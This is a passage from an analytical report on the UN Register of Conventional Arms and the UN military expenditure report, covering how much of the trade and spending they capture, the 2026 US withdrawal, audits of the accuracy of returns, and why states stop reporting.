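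The estimate counts a transfer as captured if the exporter reports it, even if the importer doesn't. Most importers don't report, and only three of the ten largest did for 2017. Those three accounted for 20 per cent of world imports, and Wezeman judged that all importers' returns together covered substantially less than half of the trade. That year 29 exporters named 86 countries as customers, and 33 of those countries filed their own returns. Half of the entries in exporters' returns concerned a customer that had not reported. Saudi Arabia's neighbours can learn from the Register what it has bought only through its suppliers' returns.

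The 90 per cent figure also depends on the large exporters reporting every year and leaving out nothing important. It is doubtful that their reports are complete, since returns often omit transfers that other sources record. The large exporters did report fairly regularly for a long time, with some gaps. According to SIPRI, France and Israel did not report for 2018, though both had reported for almost every other year since 1992.

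Finally, the estimate is a share of international trade, so it leaves out the weapons that countries build for their own forces.

### How much military spending the expenditure report captures

When a government doesn't report its military spending, no other party reports it, so the expenditure report's coverage depends entirely on which governments file. The 2025 list of 62 states allows a rough calculation of that coverage.

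SIPRI (2026) lists the 40 countries with the largest military budgets in its fact sheet *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, and 20 of them appear among the 62. One of the 20 is Kuwait. SIPRI puts its spending at $8.1 billion, the 35th highest in the world, but since Kuwait filed a nil return, none of that money appears in the UN's figures. The other 19 range from Germany, at $114 billion, down to Czechia, at $7.1 billion. Together they spent about $632 billion. The world total was $2,887 billion, so:

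632 / 2,887 ≈ 22 per cent

This leaves out reporting states that spend too little to make SIPRI's top 40, such as Albania and Uruguay. Countries outside the top 40 spent $175 billion in total. If all of them had reported, the share would rise to 28 per cent, so the true figure is between 22 and 28 per cent. SIPRI's figures are for 2025 and most of the returns cover 2024, but this makes only a small difference. It probably overstates coverage, because the United States, which is not among the reporting states, accounted for a larger share of world spending in 2024.

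A third of the world's governments reported about a quarter of the world's military spending. Of the five largest spenders (the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India), only Germany reported. The other four accounted for 54 per cent of the world total.

The 2024 list has 54 states, eight fewer than the 2025 list, but it includes the United States, which filed on 22 April 2024. Using the same spending figures and method, those 54 states cover about 55 per cent of world military spending. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reporting states rose by 15 per cent while coverage fell by more than half, almost entirely because the United States was missing from the 2025 list. Without the United States, the 2024 list would also have covered 22 per cent.

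Four more returns arrived after the 2025 list was published, and UNODA's total of 66 includes them without naming the states. If one came from the United States, coverage would be back at about 55 per cent. The total would be 66 either way, although the military spending covered would differ by $954 billion.

### The United States leaves the Register

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the UN Register of Conventional Arms but not the UN military expenditure report.

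The Register has no members, and a state takes part simply by filing a return, so it is unclear what withdrawing involves. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities", as far as the law permits. This should mean that the United States files no more returns, and perhaps that it no longer sends officials to the expert groups. There is no treaty to renounce and no notice period. A later administration could reverse the decision by filing a single return, and could also fill in the missing years, since UNODA accepts late returns.

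The administration gave no reason specific to the Register. The order followed a review of international organisations that Trump had begun in February 2025. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House argued that the 66 bodies as a group undermined American independence, promoted "globalist agendas" or wasted taxpayers' money by dealing with important issues ineffectively. The argument about money is weak in the Register's case, because the 2016 expert group described a secretariat in which one senior official oversaw the Register, and was considering whether the work needed one full-time assistant. The charge of ineffectiveness is more serious, given the participation figures, but the exit of the largest exporter makes the Register even less effective.

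Gun-rights groups made a more specific case. AmmoLand, a firearms news site, wrote in *Trump Pulls U.S. Out of the UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2026) that the Register was the item on the list that mattered most to gun owners, because states also use it to report transfers of small arms. The National Association for Gun Rights went further in *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, writing that the Register requires countries to submit detailed reports, including on firearms for the civilian market, and that leaving was a major blow to UN efforts at "global gun control".

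This is partly right. UNODA's list of small arms includes revolvers, self-loading pistols and rifles, all types that civilians also buy. But the Register is voluntary, as AmmoLand itself describes it, and its basic data are counts of weapons that don't identify their owners. An administration worried about gun owners could have left the separate small-arms form blank and continued to report tanks, aircraft and missiles.

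Most critics addressed the 66 withdrawals together. A spokesperson for UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 8 January that Guterres regretted the decision, and current and former senior officials called it short-sighted, according to *U.S. exit from dozens of international organizations draws sharp criticism* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Middle East Eye, a news site, singled out the Register as one of several bodies on the list whose concerns had generally mattered to American administrations of either party. The record supports this, since the United States reported for 2017 and 2018, during Trump's first term, and American officials served on the expert groups of 2016 and 2022.

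It is unclear whether the United States has filed since the order. Its return for 2025 would have been due on 31 May 2026. Nijs's count of 72 returns for that year, made in August, does not name the states that filed, but the United States is unlikely to be among them because a return would contradict the memorandum. The count is only four below the latest total for 2024, and late returns for 2025 are probably still to come, so it gives no sign that other states have followed the United States in withdrawing.

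The effect on coverage could be far larger. The United States supplied 42 per cent of the world's arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI (2026). If the Register covered 90 per cent of the trade before, it would cover about 48 per cent without any record of American exports. Reports from countries that import American arms will make up some of the loss. If those countries reported as patchily as importers in general did for 2017, they would restore less than half of the missing 42 points, leaving coverage between 48 and 69 per cent. The upper part of that range looks more likely than it would have a decade ago, because arms imports by European states, which usually report, more than trebled between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

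## How complete and accurate the reports are

The participation count includes every return, whether or not its contents are accurate. Researchers can check a Register return by comparing it with the return of the other state in the deal, a method called mirror comparison. They can also compare it with a record that neither government compiled, usually SIPRI's arms transfers database, which draws on open sources such as national export reports, officials' statements and company announcements.

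Mirror comparison, which checks an exporter's report against the importer's, shows where two governments disagree. UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), a page from the Register's website, calls this "a built-in verification mechanism" but acknowledges that not all transfers match. The comparison works only if both states file, and it cannot detect a transfer that both leave out. SIPRI's database can reveal such a transfer, but only if the deal has become public. The database also excludes small arms, so the Stimson Center's *Arms Trade Transparency in Conflict* (2023), which uses it to check treaty reports on arms for Ukraine, covers only major weapons. Military expenditure reports can be checked only against outside estimates.

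Two governments can report the same transfer differently even when both are honest. The United States does not count leased or loaned weapons as transfers, because it keeps legal ownership, but the states that receive them often do. Some importers assemble weapons from foreign kits and report them as domestic production. Timing can also cause mismatches. The United States handed several F-16 fighters to Iraq in 2014, but they did not fly there until 2015. Some governments do not report actual deliveries. Britain reported sending eight Typhoon combat aircraft to Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported 11. The British figure was a yearly average calculated from export licences that ran for several years.

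### What the audits found

SIPRI (2015) compared the returns for 2014 that had arrived by September 2015. It found 50 cases in which both the exporter and the importer had filed a return. In five, the two returns agreed exactly. In six, both states reported the transfer but gave different numbers. In the other 39, only one state reported the transfer.

Wezeman did a fuller audit of the returns for 2017. The unit was the line, a single entry such as "23 tanks to Czechia".

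| | Exporters' lines | Importers' lines |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Register's scope, or a mistake in the number | 78 | 23 |
| No return from the other state | 141 | 7 |
| No recipient named | 6 | 0 |
| Checkable, with a match | 20 | 20 |
| Checkable, without a match | 61 | 33 |
| Total | 306 | 83 |

Only 25 per cent of the checkable export lines and 38 per cent of the checkable import lines had a match, even though Wezeman accepted numbers that differed by up to 25 per cent.

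An unmatched export line and an unmatched import line may be differing accounts of the same transfer. If none of them are, the lines describe 114 transfers, and the exporting and importing governments gave similar accounts of 18 per cent. If every unmatched import line has a partner among the unmatched export lines, there were 81 transfers and the share is 25 per cent. In the audit for 2014, both governments reported 11 of 50 transfers, or 22 per cent, which is within that range.

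Reports matched much more often for some weapons than for others. Importers reported 20 tanks that fell within the Register's scope, and all 20 had a match. Exporters reported 154 attack helicopters and importers 11, and none of them matched. The nil returns are more worrying. Exporters named 33 customers that had filed their own returns, and 15 of them reported that they had imported nothing. Some may have received only museum pieces, which they did not need to report, but this is unlikely to explain all 15.

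Both audits cover years of low participation, so neither can show whether returns have become more accurate since participation began to recover. The audits are also not independent, because Siemon Wezeman worked on both. SIPRI's yearbook for 2019 refers readers to the 2017 audit for the quality of returns.

### One sale in three records

In 2014 the United States delivered to India five new P-8I patrol aircraft, which hunt ships and submarines and can carry anti-ship missiles. Both governments filed returns for that year, but neither listed the aircraft. Mirror comparison of the two returns would not have revealed the omission. SIPRI noticed it because its own data included the delivery.

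The definition of a combat aircraft doesn't seem to justify the omission. Category IV covers fixed-wing aircraft equipped to attack targets with guided missiles, and the American return did list the anti-ship missiles supplied for these aircraft. It also listed five P-3Bs, an older type that the P-8 replaces, for Pakistan, although those were probably still in the United States for upgrades. The American return for 2023, nine years later, did count P-8s as combat aircraft, listing three for New Zealand and two for Norway. The United States Mission to the OSCE also circulated that return in Vienna as *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025).

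The missile entry also revealed the sale, since a reader could ask what would fire the missiles. Coe and Vaynman cite this sort of unintended inference to explain why states withhold information. But this sale was already public, so a mistake is more likely than concealment.

### What governments leave out

A government may omit a transfer as a matter of policy. In 2017 Russia supplied at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, and neither government reported them. Russia also delivered up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters to Egypt that year. The manufacturer and the Russian presidential office announced these deliveries, but Russia left them out of its report, and Egypt did not file one. Wezeman and colleagues found that Russia has never reported an export to Algeria or Egypt, a pattern too consistent to be accidental.

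Other omissions look careless. Britain left three frigates for Oman out of its returns for 2013 and 2014. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea in its return for 2016, but left the other 18 out of its return for 2017. SIPRI noted that other sources, including Pentagon and State Department publications, had reported all the transfers missing from the American returns for those years. Secrecy is a poor explanation for omitting transfers that another department has made public, and neither government lacks staff. Perhaps officials take little care over the returns because they expect few people to check them.

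Carelessness can also inflate the figures. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16s to Egypt in 2013, but it delivered only eight before suspending most military aid. The other 12 arrived in 2015.

States sometimes withhold the buyer's name. Italy's return for 2017 gave a total for each category of weapon but no destinations, although Italy had named its customers in earlier years.

Missiles are the category in which states most often hide numbers. For 2017, China reported exporting missiles or launchers to Pakistan but entered the quantity as "Not declared", and Sweden entered "Classified" for one export and one import. Australia would not say how many it had bought from the United States, but the United States reported four, which shows that a state cannot keep a number secret if its supplier reports it. Wezeman explains that missiles are ammunition, and the size of a state's ammunition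 stocks often reveals more about its ability to fight than the number of its tanks or ships. These missile entries are the clearest sign in the returns of the trade-off between transparency and security, because Sweden and Australia are otherwise fairly open.

Because the description column is optional, its usefulness varies even within a single return. The United States Mission to the OSCE listed 20 helicopters for Saudi Arabia as AH-64Es, a specific model of Apache, but described three for Singapore only as "Attack Helicopters", which repeats the name of the category. It described eight missiles for Japan only as "Missile".

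The United States has improved its reporting on small arms. SIPRI complained in 2015 that it gave less detail on them than Britain did, but its return for 2023 has about ten pages listing pistols, rifles, machine guns and grenade launchers by recipient. Background information on holdings and domestic production is still incomplete. Britain and Japan, which Wezeman ranks among the most transparent countries, withheld the size of their missile stocks for 2017, citing national security. India's return for 2014 left out the tanks and combat aircraft that India had assembled from Russian kits or built under licence. These might have appeared under domestic production instead, but India gave no figures for it.

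A return may also contain no data. In its return for 2013, Qatar stated only that it was not seeking to stockpile more weapons than it needed. In 2013 and 2014 it announced arms purchases far larger than any it had made before.

Some governments do the opposite and report many items that pose no military threat. Of the 35 entries in Britain's list of major arms exports for 2014, only two were for military users. Most of the rest were old ships going for scrap or vintage aircraft and vehicles for museums and collectors. Britain usually marks such items in the remarks column, so readers can disregard them. Other states' reports are less clear. Ireland, for example, reported six machine guns, imported for testing, as battle tanks. Neither Ireland nor Britain reported an armed patrol ship that Ireland had received from Britain.

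Even a perfect return would omit much military equipment. The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) notes that the Register's categories exclude military electronics and sensors, as well as the transport and tanker aircraft that let a force operate far from home. They also exclude aircraft bombs and artillery shells, which matter a lot once a war has started.

### Arms sent to countries at war

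Ukraine became the world's largest arms importer in 2021–25, and at least 36 states supplied it with major weapons, according to SIPRI (2026). Several of them reported these transfers in detail. The American return for 2023 lists 897 armoured vehicles for Ukraine, most of them by model, along with 144 artillery pieces and four helicopters. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Information Exchange on Conventional Arms Transfers* (2024) names Ukraine as a recipient of tanks. Britain's return for 2024, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Report of international conventional arms transfers*, lists five Challenger 2 tanks for Ukraine. Litnarovych's article on a Ukrainian news site, *Tanks, Missiles, and 184,000 Drones. Here’s What’s Inside Britain’s Huge Ukraine Arsenal*, reports that Britain declared tanks, armoured vehicles, naval craft, missiles and some 184,000 drones for 2025.

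The American return has an obvious gap, however. It lists four HIMARS rocket launchers for Ukraine under artillery, but no missiles or rockets. The form had a place for them, since the United States reported rocket pods for Poland under missiles. It is hard to believe that Ukraine received the launchers without rockets. The same return lists three F-35 fighters, 58 armoured vehicles and more than 21,000 rifles for Israel, whose war in Gaza began that October, but no missiles. That may be accurate, since the form does not cover bombs or short-range missiles.

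Poland is the most instructive case because it still files returns but has become much less open. It has not reported the major weapons it donated to Ukraine since 2022, according to *Poland Made Its Arms Imports Classified*, an article on the Polish defence news site Defence24. By April 2023 Poland had confirmed giving Ukraine 250 T-72 tanks, according to Finabel (2023), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. Yet Poland's return for 2024 lists 295 armoured vehicles and 106 artillery pieces for Ukraine, as Kohanets (2025) reported. The Defence24 and Kohanets accounts are compatible if the return covers sales but not gifts. Defence24 also found that Poland's 2023 figures to the UN differed from those in its foreign ministry's export report.

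In its return for 2024, Poland also left out its imports of major weapons for the first time, while still reporting 3,504 light anti-tank weapons from Norway and 192 recoilless rifles from Sweden. South Korea's returns fill part of the gap, showing that Poland received 84 K2 tanks, 112 K9 howitzers and 12 FA-50 light combat aircraft in 2022–24. But missing imports can be traced this way only if the supplier reports. Poland buys even more from the United States, which had not filed for 2024 when Defence24 made its comparison and has since left the Register. Given the trade-off between transparency and security, Poland's omission is what one would expect from a state with a war next door, but a count of participants would not show it.

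The reports can also mislead when weapons pass through several countries. In 2024 Poland sold Ukraine 78 Gvozdika howitzers, and in the same year Bulgaria reported exporting 33 of the same type to Poland. If these were among the 78, anyone adding up the exporters' returns would count them twice. Bulgaria's recent returns also name Czechia as the final importer of 22 T-72 tanks and 43 armoured personnel carriers, according to The Sofia Globe's *Reports show Bulgaria’s weapons exports to Ukraine, other countries, in 2022*. Czechia has supported Ukraine, so it may have sent some of them there. In that case, the Bulgarian and Czech returns could match without showing where the weapons ended up.

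The suppliers' returns are most complete on vehicles and guns, which many of these governments had already announced as proof of their support. The returns also come too late to give early warning of a build-up. The United States sent its 2023 return to the OSCE in February 2025, two years after the earliest transfers it covers.

### How the choice of form hides military spending

In the expenditure report, a state can withhold detail by choosing a shorter form. Israel used the single-figure form for 2024, when it was at war, and reported spending 172.8 billion shekels. The total doesn't show how much went on ammunition, reservists or new aircraft.

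The official count of forms makes the 2025 returns look more detailed than they are. The United Nations lists Kazakhstan's return as standardized, but the published entry is one sentence with one figure. Lithuania and Lebanon used the simplified form but gave only a total for each type of cost, without dividing it between land, naval, air and other forces. Austria used the standardized form but, like Australia, left blank all the lines for particular kinds of weapon.

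Some entries contain obvious errors. Montenegro listed nearly all its military spending under the navy, including €17 million for armoured vehicles. The components of Albania's construction spending add up to 410 million leks less than the reported total. These errors are small and almost certainly unintentional, but anyone who read the tables before publication could have caught them.

SIPRI's spending estimates allow a rough check on the totals. The table below estimates 2024 spending from SIPRI's 2025 figures by removing each country's real growth and 2 to 3 per cent inflation. It uses average exchange rates of about $1.13 to the euro and 3.45 shekels to the dollar.

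| State | Its own return for 2024 | Implied by SIPRI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €70.4 billion | about €80 billion | +13% |
| Italy | €29.4 billion | about €35 billion | +19% |
| Israel | 172.8 billion shekels | about 170 billion shekels | −2% |

The conversion could be off by a few per cent, so the Israeli figures agree as closely as one could expect, though perhaps only because SIPRI relies on the same official data. The German and Italian gaps are too large for the conversion to explain and probably reflect different definitions of military spending. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and Germany may pay for some of its aid to Ukraine from outside the budget it reported. Italy reported only €97 million for research and development, which is very little for the world's sixth-largest arms exporter, so other ministries may be paying for some of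 that work. Differences in how paramilitary forces and pensions are counted can cause similar gaps.

Japan dealt with this problem well. In its notes, it listed 224.6 billion yen of spending on American bases and related measures that the table leaves out, about 3 per cent of the reported total. It also explained that the figures are budgeted amounts rather than actual spending. Ireland stated that it had left out its defence ministry's civil servants and that its figures were not final. Readers can use notes like these to adjust a total and understand why it differs from other totals.

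Such notes would be most useful from states whose spending is hardest for outsiders to measure. SIPRI marks its figures for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia as estimates. These estimates total $693 billion, or 24 per cent of world military spending, and none of the four states filed a return in 2025. SIPRI puts China's spending at $336 billion. A Chinese return on the standardized form would at least show how much the government counts as research or as spending on forces outside the army, navy and air force, two items that official defence budgets often omit.

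### The nil returns from Kuwait and Liberia

Two of the eight nil returns filed in 2025 are clearly false, because the countries that filed them, Kuwait and Liberia, have armed forces. In an entry dated 17 March, Kuwait told the UN that it "possesses neither armed nor military forces" and spent nothing on them in 2024. Liberia's entry, dated 10 April, is identical apart from the country's name.

Kuwait was the world's ninth-largest arms importer in 2021–25, according to SIPRI. The American return for 2023 shows that Kuwait received 60 air-to-air missiles, 36 missile launchers and 477 heavy machine guns that year. A reader could therefore use a return prepared for one UN instrument to disprove Kuwait's statement to the other.

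Deception is unlikely, because nobody could hope to hide an air force this way. The entries for Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which really have no armed forces, contain the same sentence, so it probably comes from a template. An official who meant "we have nothing to report" may have chosen the nil form without realising what it meant. The UN published the sentence anyway, and both countries count as participants for 2025.

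### What official figures add

The returns are still useful despite these faults, even though SIPRI's data are more complete. Wezeman and colleagues, who work on SIPRI's data themselves, argue that open sources are fallible and not always a good basis for talks between governments. A minister can dismiss a research institute's estimate of the country's tank imports more easily than a number the same government sent to the UN. An official figure also gives other governments something definite to ask about, even when it is wrong.

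The returns sometimes contain information that no other source has. France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles for nine countries. Many of the contracts were already public, but some of the numbers were not. According to Wezeman, much of what China and Russia have reported was also new or more exact than earlier information. An incomplete return from a secretive government can therefore add more new information than a full one from a government that already publishes everything elsewhere.

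Poor returns are avoidable. Wezeman and colleagues found that South-East Asian states had given the number of items for every transfer they reported, and had described the weapons in every return on imports since 1995. None seems to have systematically left out its trade with a particular country. Malaysia's return for 2021 listed six helicopters and 48 missiles, which matches SIPRI's count. These states have far smaller bureaucracies than the United States or Britain, so the quality of a return seems to depend less on resources than on whether officials take the task seriously.

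A few states also volunteer much more than the minimum. In its return for 2023, the United States reported holding 4,114 tanks, 3,612 combat aircraft, 291 warships and 55,637 missiles and launchers. It also reported buying 64 combat aircraft and eight warships that year, but no tanks. Such figures partly correct the Register's bias against importers. If the United States files no more returns, the Register will lose this information along with the US record of its exports.

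## Why states stop reporting, according to officials and expert groups

Many governments have never publicly explained why they stopped reporting. The expert groups of 2009 and 2013 wanted the Secretary-General to ask whether the lack of a full small-arms category kept states away from the Register, and the 2016 group recommended a questionnaire on the problems of reporting. Yet in 2024 Wezeman and colleagues described the reasons for low participation as poorly understood. The evidence consists of a few interviews, expert group discussions, and the timing of changes in reporting.

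### Interviews in South East Asia

The interviews come from SIPRI's 2023 project on the 11 states of South East Asia. Those states filed 137 returns for the years 1992–2022, out of a possible 331 (counting Timor-Leste from 2002, when it joined the UN). Singapore filed 29, Viet Nam 23 and Malaysia 21, while Laos filed two, Timor-Leste one and Myanmar none. The number of states reporting peaked for 2002, then fell to five for 2012 and two for 2013.

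SIPRI sought the views of governments in the region, and officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore responded. They said the roughly three months between UNODA's request and the deadline was too short. Their governments had an established procedure, but it was cumbersome because several agencies had to agree on the figures and each released information on its own timetable. Staff turnover made this worse, because new officials could not always find out what the government had decided before or why. Some interviewees said reporting had relied on particular colleagues. The Register's bias against importers did not affect the three governments' decisions.

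The deadline explains late returns better than missing ones, because UNODA adds late returns to its database. The dates also count against this explanation, since seven of the region's ten states at the time reported for 1996, when the deadline was a month earlier, on 30 April.

Staff turnover is more plausible, because it could explain the long gaps in the record. The Philippines last reported for 2008, and Malaysia filed nothing for 2013–20. If the one person who knows the procedure leaves, a government may take years to start reporting again. But turnover also weakens the testimony, because SIPRI was asking officials in 2023 about lapses that began 10 or 15 years earlier, in ministries that had kept poor records of their decisions. The interviews are good evidence of what makes reporting difficult now, but much weaker evidence of why these governments stopped.

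Three self-selected respondents cannot represent 11 states, let alone the wider group of developing countries to which Wezeman and colleagues extend their findings. SIPRI also promised not to attribute the answers, so readers cannot tell whether a complaint came from Singapore, which almost always reports, or from the Philippines, which had stopped reporting. The project aimed to promote the Register and received money from a UN trust fund, so an official whose government had lost interest might well have found it easier to blame the deadline than to say so.

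Nobody seems to have published similar interviews about the expenditure report.

### The expert group's list

The 2022 expert group thought participation in the Register was close to "crisis" levels. Its report, reprinted in UNODA's *The Global Reported Arms Trade* (2023), gives much the same administrative reasons as the officials in South East Asia: too few people assigned to reporting, frequent staff changes, and weak coordination between ministries. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, add the growing burden on governments with reports due to several bodies, a problem others call reporting fatigue.

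Some of the experts also saw a decline in political will. Many governments worry most about terrorism and organised crime, and a register of tanks and warships does little against either. These experts wanted to make small arms a full eighth category. Others pointed out that almost every country imports some rifles or pistols, so many states could no longer file a nil return and would have to compile data they had never needed before.

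The experts put part of the blame on the UN. The Register's online reporting tool was available only in English, which they thought had probably reduced participation in Africa and the Americas. The secretariat lacked the staff for its basic tasks, and the experts asked whether it had acted on an earlier recommendation to contact states that reported their arms transfers elsewhere but not to the Register.

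The list doesn't rank these causes or say how many states each one affects. The report uses "the Group" for points on which all members agreed and "experts" where their views differed, and it mostly attributes the explanations to "experts". The members also represented governments, and citing a staff shortage at a colleague's ministry is more diplomatic than citing a lack of interest. Holtom and colleagues don't provide independent confirmation, because Holtom had advised every expert group since 2013.

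If the absence of small arms kept states away, participation should have improved after 2016, when the "seven-plus-one" formula gave these weapons a more prominent place. Participation fell instead. According to UNODA's guide, by the time the 2022 group met, 49 states had reported for 2017 and 41 for 2020, although at least 70 per cent of those reporting each year used the new formula. This is a weak test because these weapons remained on a separate, more optional form, but it suggests that the absence of small arms kept few states away.

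The language of the online tool does not seem to determine whether states report either. The Register's forms are available in all six official UN languages, and states can send them by email or post. The Arms Trade Treaty's online tool is also available in all six languages, but Nijs shows parties used it for only 13 of 71 reports for 2018 and 6 of 72 for 2025. Participation is also very low in Oceania, where English is widely used.

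### Capacity against political will

The 2022 group's figures do not show the pattern that staff shortages should produce. An office short of staff should miss some years and report in others, so the number of states reporting at least once in four years should stay high even as the average number reporting each year falls.

| Transfers in | Average returns a year | States reporting at least once | Average nil returns a year |
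|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | 118 | 144 | 51 |
| 2013–16 | 53 | 78 | 13 |
| 2017–20 | 45 | 59 | 5 |

States that reported at least once in 2000–03 did so in 82 per cent of those years on average. In 2017–20 the average was 76 per cent, so participating states were almost as regular as before, but there were 85 fewer of them. Most of the decline came from states that stopped reporting for years at a time, which suggests that their procedures had collapsed or they had decided to stop, rather than that they had trouble completing the form each year.

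The fall in nil returns is harder to attribute to workload, because a government with no transfers has little to compile and the UN has offered a simplified nil form since the 2000 group recommended one. Nil returns account for 46 of the 73 returns lost between the first and last periods, and for the whole fall between the second and the last. (The group's report also puts nil returns at 59 per cent of the total for 2000–03, but its averages give 43 per cent.) The experts linked the loss of nil returns to political will.

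Even a nil return, though, needs an official who reads the UN's request, knows what the Register is and has the authority to reply. "Capacity" covers both the labour of collecting data and having somebody responsible for reporting, and a simpler form helps only with the labour. A ministry will assign somebody only if it cares enough about reporting. For small states with few weapons to report, the most likely explanation is low priority: an official left, the government did not assign a successor, and nobody abroad complained. This reflects a lack of will as well as capacity, but it doesn't imply that these governments object to transparency.

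The administrative explanation fits wealthier states less well. The UN's group of Western European and other states has 30 members, including the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel. The tables in UNODA's guide list 27 of them for the 2013 reporting cycle, 17 for 2016 and 24 for 2022. These states are unlikely to have lost the staff needed to report and then regained them. The low point came in the year when the first reports under the Arms Trade Treaty were due, so some officials may have put the compulsory report ahead of the voluntary one. Part of the dip may also be due to returns that the UN overlooked.

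The largest exporters have mostly kept reporting. Holtom and colleagues found that half of the top 20 had filed for at least 27 of the Register's first 30 years, and that national laws often require them to report their exports anyway. In those countries, officials have compiled the figures before UNODA asks for them. This partly supports the administrative explanation, since it shows that routine helps a state keep reporting.

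A shortage of staff does not explain why large powers fail to report. The United States left the Register because its president ordered it to, after decades of filing some of the longest returns. China, Russia and India were all missing from the 2025 list of military expenditure returns, though each has enough staff to complete a form that asks for one number. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that it regarded the Register as a key instrument for transparency, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), so a government may support one scheme and ignore the other.

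Viet Nam may be an example of a state that reports when it has little to reveal. It filed nothing for 2017–21, and Holtom and colleagues note that Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to it in 2021. Viet Nam then filed a nil return for 2022 on 28 April 2023, more than a month before the deadline, so it could presumably have reported the aircraft a year earlier. But it has declared transfers in seven of its 23 returns, so it does not always stay silent when it has something to report, and the timing could be a coincidence.

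Singapore shows that a small state can keep reporting if it wants to. When SIPRI checked in November 2023, the only years missing were 2013 and 2022. Singapore's delegate told the same UN committee in 2025 that it had reported regularly since 1993, and making such statements gives a government a reason to ensure its reports are filed.

### Workshops and simpler forms

The remedies offer another way to weigh these explanations. If workload is the main obstacle, participation should rise when reporting gets easier.

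The 2000 expert group recommended regional workshops along with the simplified nil form. Participation peaked soon afterwards, and the 2003 group was pleased with the progress. But participation later collapsed even though UNODA kept holding workshops, so any benefit did not last. This is consistent with officials learning the procedure at a workshop and then changing jobs.

The South East Asian officials appreciated a UNODA workshop in May 2023, but would have preferred training in much smaller groups, or even one-to-one. Viet Nam had returned to the Register the month before, so the workshop cannot explain its return. In 2025, one delegation in an Arms Trade Treaty working group warned that outreach and assistance did not always lead states to submit their overdue reports straight away. Holtom and colleagues also expect that capacity-building alone will not increase reporting.

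The average number of nil returns fell from 13 a year to five even after the 2016 group recommended a three-year rolling nil return. Officials may have had trouble finding the option, because an expert group did not update the nil forms to accommodate it until 2022. The earlier figures therefore do not settle whether the option works when officials know about it.

The online tool was meant to save time too, but one government told the UN that entering its data was "laborious and difficult" and asked to upload a spreadsheet instead. It also wanted a single tool for reporting under both the Register and the Arms Trade Treaty.

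### The tick-box

The most promising remedy is a tick-box on the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting form, available since the reports on 2021, that lets a government reuse its treaty report for the Register. This takes almost no extra work because the government has already collected the data.

*The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, a September 2022 commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 40 returns to the Register for 2021, which would have been the lowest total ever. It noted that 18 treaty parties had ticked the new box but UNODA had not yet processed their reports. The total for 2021 has since reached 65.

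Nijs gives the number of treaty reports that parties allowed the treaty's secretariat to pass on to UNODA:

| Transfers in | Treaty reports | Passed on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 44% |
| 2023 | 81 | 41 | 51% |
| 2024 | 78 | 41 | 53% |
| 2025 (so far) | 70 | 41 | 59% |

The share rose by 20 percentage points, but the number of reports passed on has not changed since 2023. If there had been 80 treaty reports for 2025, as there were for 2021, the 41 reports passed on would have made up 51 per cent. So about 12 points of the rise came from more states agreeing to share their reports, and about seven came from the fall in treaty reports. Some reports for 2025 will still arrive late, which could raise or lower the share.

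A report passed on does not always add a return to the Register, because the same state might have filed with it anyway. Holtom and colleagues checked this in October 2022 and found that 11 of the 18 states that had ticked the box were already in the Register's figures. The other seven raised the total at that point from 40 to 47.

If the same proportion held for 2025, about 16 of the 41 reports would be extra returns, and the Register would have had about 56 returns without them instead of 72. The total for 2020, the last year before the box, was 41 when the expert group counted it, so the box would explain roughly half of the increase since then. This is a rough estimate. States that used to file directly may now tick the box because it is easier, which would make its real effect smaller. In principle, anywhere from none to all of the 41 reports could be extra returns.

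Some evidence suggests that the recovery has brought in new participants. For 2021, the regional tables in UNODA's guide list 57 states, 16 more than for 2020. Ten of the 16 came from outside the two mainly European groups, including five from Africa, which had none the year before. The 2022 expert group counted 26 UN members that had never reported. In UNODA's more recent figures the number is 18, which suggests that eight have since reported for the first time. Neither source shows how many of these states used the tick-box.

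Other changes came at about the same time. The 2022 expert group proposed an "informal group of friends" of the Register to encourage participation, and that December the UN General Assembly expressed concern about the low number of returns and the secretariat's lack of resources. UNODA published its new guide and held training workshops in the spring of 2023. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had also drawn far more attention to arms transfers. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2021 cannot separate the effects of these events from the effect of the box.

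For 2025, 29 states left the box empty, and workload is no longer much of an excuse. Some probably file with the Register directly, and others may not know about the option. The officials SIPRI interviewed did not seem fully aware of it, although one responded that it "would definitely help save time". The rest may not want the publicity. Treaty parties can restrict their reports to one another, while every Register return is public. Nijs shows that 30 per cent of the treaty reports for 2025 were not public, which leaves about 49 that were. If most of the 41 states that ticked the box were among those 49, few other states are likely to be willing to tick it.

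The box also cannot help with states outside the treaty, and only one of the 11 South East Asian states, the Philippines, had joined by early 2024. For states that do use the box, the Register now depends on their treaty reports, so a government that falls behind on those will be missing from the Register too.

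## Whether reporting has changed trust or behaviour

The General Assembly set up the Register mainly to prevent "excessive and destabilizing accumulations of arms". If the Register served this purpose, governments would at least occasionally read a return and then ask a neighbour to explain a build-up, revise their estimate of a threat, or cut back a purchase.

There are few documented cases of reporting changing trust or behaviour. *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Wezeman, 2003) reviewed the Register's first ten years and concluded that it had achieved few of its stated goals, which included reducing arms transfers.

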